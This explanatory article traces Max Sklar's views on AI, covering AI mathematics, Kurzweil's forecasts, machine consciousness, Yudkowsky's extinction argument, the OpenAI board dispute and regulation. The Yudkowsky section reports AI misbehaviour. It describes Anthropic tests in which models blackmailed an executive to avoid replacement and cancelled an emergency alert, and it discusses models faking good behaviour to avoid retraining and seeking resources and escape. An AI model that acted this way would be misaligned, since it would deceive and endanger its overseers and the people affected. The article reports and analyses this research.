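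That month, a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack doesn't break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advises organisations to keep moving to cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The "conundrum" for banking and security that Sklar feared has not happened. However, his expectation that AI's mathematics would mostly lack practical uses for quite a while fits the unit distance result better than this one, since standards bodies had to respond to the lattice papers within days.

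### Robots and jobs

In the same episode he was more hopeful about robots than about mathematics. He discussed Dobb-E, a household robot from NYU and Meta that learns by imitating demonstrations and had succeeded at 81% of its tasks in real homes. Sklar thought a robot butler would quickly follow the self-driving car, and that the world of *The Jetsons* might arrive "very soon", though this time he didn't explain how long that was. If failures are independent, a robot with an 81% success rate would complete five chores in a row only about 35% of the time. He had noticed the problem himself with the Roomba robot vacuum, which he said had barely improved in twenty years.

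He also discussed Spotify's layoffs of 17% of its staff. He thought the slump in engineering jobs would end eventually, and that engineers were better off at small companies for now unless they could work on AI research. He said OpenAI had "a great shot" at becoming a trillion-dollar company but probably wouldn't own AI entirely.

### Kurzweil's dates

Sklar and Bell returned to long-range forecasts in August 2024, with two episodes on Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Kurzweil's 2005 book had popularised "the singularity", which Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) describes as the next stage of evolution, in which people and machines merge. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his predictions that AI will do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with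 it.

Kurzweil bases this on a "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technological progress. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, so if it all happened between 2029 and 2045, intelligence would have to double about every six months. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a function becomes infinite. An exponential is finite on every date, however steep it gets. A function such as 1/(2045 − t) does become infinite at 2045, but it needs a growth rate that keeps rising. Kurzweil's argument doesn't require a literal infinity, but without one, the exponential trend alone doesn't make 2045 a special year.

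These are Kurzweil's forecasts, and it isn't clear how far Sklar agrees with them, because neither episode's notes include his verdict. According to Metacast, the second episode also covered nanotechnology, "computronium" (hypothetical matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) and "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year.

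His remarks from the previous December suggest that he expected slower progress than Kurzweil did. If AI could do everything a person can by 2029, a string of mathematical breakthroughs shouldn't take until 2043. Sklar may have changed his mind in the next eight months, or never compared the two dates. The results of 2026 came much closer to Kurzweil's schedule than to a literal reading of Sklar's. They don't establish that Kurzweil is right about 2029, because most human work can't be checked line by line the way a proof can.

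### Machine consciousness

Sklar has been much firmer about consciousness. In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and then its chief scientist, tweeted that today's large neural networks may be "slightly conscious". Sklar discussed the row that followed in episode 213, "Artificial Consciousness Controversy". In a December 2023 episode he recalled the claim as "a little bit conscious" and called it "ridiculous", but gave no argument against it. He also dropped the "may" at one point, which made the tweet sound more certain than it was. He praised Sutskever's engineering but thought the claim might be an example of OpenAI stoking hype.

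Sklar returned to the subject between those two episodes in *Consciousness Bets, Reverse Turing Tests, and Display Tech*, which PodM8 dates to 12 July 2023. He covered a 1998 bet in which the neuroscientist Christof Koch wagered the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023. If scientists can't agree on what marks consciousness in a brain, they have no settled test for it in software either. Sutskever's suggestion therefore has little support, but calling it "ridiculous" is also hard to justify.

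The other topic supports Sklar's case more. In a Turing test, a judge talks to a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski has suggested that a conversation with a language model may be a reverse Turing test, in which the model mirrors the intelligence and beliefs of the person questioning it. If so, someone who hopes to find a conscious machine may get answers that sound like one. This is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's descriptions of its own feelings, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has no feelings.

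Sklar's dismissal is also compatible with what he said about GPT-3. He argued that a good language model must contain a great deal of knowledge about chairs and windows, but a model could have that knowledge without feeling anything.

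## Does he think AI threatens humanity, and what does he want governments to do?

Sklar dismisses the idea of conscious machines, but that doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument that advanced AI would kill everyone, which doesn't depend on AI being conscious. The main evidence that Sklar doubts AI doom is still his "very skeptical" remark from April 2023. His views on what governments should do about AI are unknown.

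He probably addressed the subject most directly in episode 288 of The Local Maximum, "Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat to Humanity?", released on 25 July 2023. His and Bell's answers to Yudkowsky, and the predictions they ended with, are not available in writing.

Five months later Sklar retold the Q* rumour as a farce in which OpenAI's board and employees panicked and fought over what to do. He read out an article about researchers who had warned the board of a threat to humanity, and put it down to a "speculatory bubble" that had formed during the company's turmoil. His doubt here was about one rumour. He also wondered what the world would look like in 2030, once the technology had matured, and worried that AI might break encryption. So in 2023 he was sceptical that AI would cause extinction, but he didn't think it was weak or harmless.

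### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked for years on alignment. He made his case to a general audience in a *Time* essay in March 2023 and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book written with the institute's president, Nate Soares. They mean the title literally. Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that "it" refers to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the best humans at every kind of mental work.

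The argument starts from the claim that AI won't stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go is an unusually easy case, because a program can play millions of games and the winner is always clear. Sklar accepted at least part of the claim, since he expected AI to solve mathematical problems that people can't.

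The next claim is that nobody can reliably choose what such a system will pursue. On Sam Harris's podcast, Making Sense, Yudkowsky and Soares described AI as something companies grow. In training, a program measures how far a model's output is from the target, slightly adjusts billions of numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers choose the data and the procedure, but they don't write the resulting rules and can't read most of them. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened people with blackmail, though Microsoft never programmed it to do so.

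Yudkowsky compares training to evolution, which favoured people who had many descendants but produced people who use contraception. An AI trained to please its users might likewise end up pursuing something that only coincided with their approval during training. Critics reply that developers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can inspect a model, change its data and retrain it when it misbehaves. Yudkowsky's side answers that a capable model might behave well in tests to avoid being retrained. If so, good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims, although better tools for looking inside models could strengthen it.

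Sklar's closest comment on control is about networks. He found Auerbach's case about meganets convincing, but meganets escape control because they have millions of users. A person could accept that and still think a laboratory can set a single model's aims.

The third premise is that almost any aim gives an AI reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, since it can't achieve much if it is switched off or lacks resources. People would be in the way or useful as material. In a 2008 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that, to an AI, people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

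The conversation on Making Sense also covered simulated tests by Anthropic. In one, published in June 2025, a model working as a fictional firm's email assistant learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In a more extreme set-up, most of the models tested cancelled an emergency alert and let the executive die. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the tests show that models can act this way but not how often they would in ordinary use.

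Yudkowsky then argues that people would lose the conflict. In *Time* he compared it to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century", and suggested that an AI could get from the internet into the physical world by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. He doesn't claim to know the route it would take. A beginner playing a top chess program can predict that he will lose without knowing which moves the program will make. The comparison is weaker outside chess, where experiments take time, factories break down, and an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips. An AI that needed years of human help might give itself away, but it might also get that help by being useful, with people handing over the factories.

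Finally, there would be no second try. Engineers make rockets safer by studying the ones that explode, but nobody would be left to study this failure. Laboratories can practise on weaker systems, which is the main hope of people who think the problem is solvable. Yudkowsky objects that a system too weak to take over is a poor test of one that could.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so small differences in confidence about each one can change the result a lot. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets 0.8⁵, or about 33%, for the conclusion. At 95% each the result is 77%, and at 50% each it is 3%. Giving four premises 95% and the other 5% produces a similar result, about 4%. So we can't tell from "very skeptical" which premise Sklar rejected, or whether he rejected more than one.

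Soares argued in 2022 that this kind of multiplication treats survival as the default and makes disaster look like the outcome that needs a long chain of events. He thinks survival needs the long chain, because developers have to solve alignment, do it in time, and then make sure that no careless rival builds a dangerous system anyway. If each of those had an independent 50% chance, people would survive in only one case out of eight. Much of the dispute is therefore about which outcome to treat as the default, and multiplying probabilities can't settle that.

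In *Can We Survive AI?*, Harris (2025) also asked Yudkowsky and Soares why many prominent people in technology remain sceptical. Sklar is not known to have replied to their book, which came out two weeks after the newest known episode of The Local Maximum.

### The OpenAI board dispute

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join him at Microsoft. He returned as chief executive before the end of the month, with a mostly new board. Sklar covered the dismissal within four days, in "OpenAI Fails to Align". In the notes from The Local Maximum, he asks whether the cause was alignment, a clash of personalities or "oddball Corporate governance", but does not choose among them.

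By 6 December Sklar leaned clearly towards corporate politics as the explanation, and he thought everyone involved, including Altman, was engaged in it. He relied on a *Business Insider* account of Altman's quarrel with Helen Toner, a board member who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. Altman had confronted her about a paper she co-wrote that seemed to criticise OpenAI. He then approached other directors about replacing her, and some of them felt he had misrepresented their views to each other.

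Sklar disliked this. He said a lot of middle managers also tell one colleague that another agrees when that person never said so. But he didn't think Altman had crossed a "red line", and he suggested that it may not have been a good enough reason to remove him. He thought some of what Steve Jobs used to do was much worse. He would gladly have had "slippery operators" instead of frauds like Sam Bankman-Fried and Elizabeth Holmes, though he wondered whether the industry could avoid both.

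He thought Altman "absolutely has earned his role" because Altman had helped get the company to where it was. The employees' letter impressed him too. He had never seen anything like it, and said the employees almost seemed to have a bigger stake in the company than the board did.

The independent directors held no shares in OpenAI, an arrangement meant to keep money from influencing their judgement. The company was then controlled by a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity, ahead of investors and staff. Sklar's reason would be a good one at Spotify, where the board answers to shareholders, but OpenAI's directors could have had grounds to dismiss a chief executive who was making the company a great success. They also depended on him for information about how safely the company was working, so a habit of misleading them would have been a safety problem even if nobody disagreed about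 a particular model.

Later evidence supports much of Sklar's reading of Altman's dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, testified in 2025 that he had sent directors a memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against each other. His testimony closely matches the *Business Insider* story.

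Toner's account is harder to explain as office politics. In 2024 she said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. That May, Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led the company's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint came six months after Altman's dismissal and can't prove what caused it, but it makes a purely personal quarrel less believable.

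Sklar agreed with one part of Toner's criticism. When he read that her paper accused OpenAI of stoking AI hype, he added that a lot of people felt the same way. He objected to exaggeration, such as the talk of Q* as AGI, but was fairly relaxed about it because he thought the urge to hype things up "always happens". Toner and her co-authors worried more about how hype affects competitors. They praised Anthropic for delaying its Claude chatbot, and contrasted this with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off at other companies. They considered hype dangerous because it speeds up a race between companies, while Sklar treated it mostly as a reason to discount what companies say. A company that oversells this year's product could still build a dangerous one later.

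### A pause, licences and the executive order

The pause letter of March 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety rules, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. *The case for halting AI development*, a summary of an interview Tegmark gave a few hours before publication, explains that he thought safety research wasn't keeping pace with AI and saw a coordinated global pause as the only chance to change that.

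Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was too little. He didn't expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, so in *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast about the 2025 book, Soares likewise argued that the United States, China and other countries should jointly stop superintelligence.

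No leading laboratory announced a pause. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy says in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that more than 30,000 experts signed the letter, but anyone could sign it online, so the number is better evidence of public concern than of expert opinion. The Centre thinks most people then moved on and began using AI for work, school and birthday parties.

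Licensing was a milder proposal. On 16 May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences of companies that broke safety rules. Supporters liked having a check before release. Opponents feared that the rules would protect the large companies that had asked for them, because smaller companies couldn't afford the paperwork.

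President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Ten thousand of the best AI chips of the time, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would have taken about 290 days to reach that threshold. The order did not require companies to get a licence. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

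No statement by Sklar on the pause letter, licensing or the executive order was found. His podcast, The Local Maximum, was covering AI at the time. It released "Stop Making AI Boring" three weeks after the letter and an episode on Google's answer to OpenAI the day after Altman's testimony, but neither title mentions regulation.

Other episodes give some idea of his interest in government power. In the autumn of 2023 he covered the antitrust cases against Google and Amazon. The Local Maximum also lists episodes on copyright and an interview with Stephan Kinsella called "The Fallacy of Intellectual Property", a title that reflects Kinsella's view and may not reflect Sklar's. Early in 2023 he asked Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, whether TikTok could serve the Chinese government and whether American services deserved similar suspicion. He had also set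 out his hopes for a decentralised communication network, according to The Local Maximum's notes on Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter.

A taste for decentralisation is compatible with different views on AI rules. It could lead Sklar to oppose licences, because they might entrench OpenAI and Google, or equally to support limits on the largest systems, because only those same few companies can build them.
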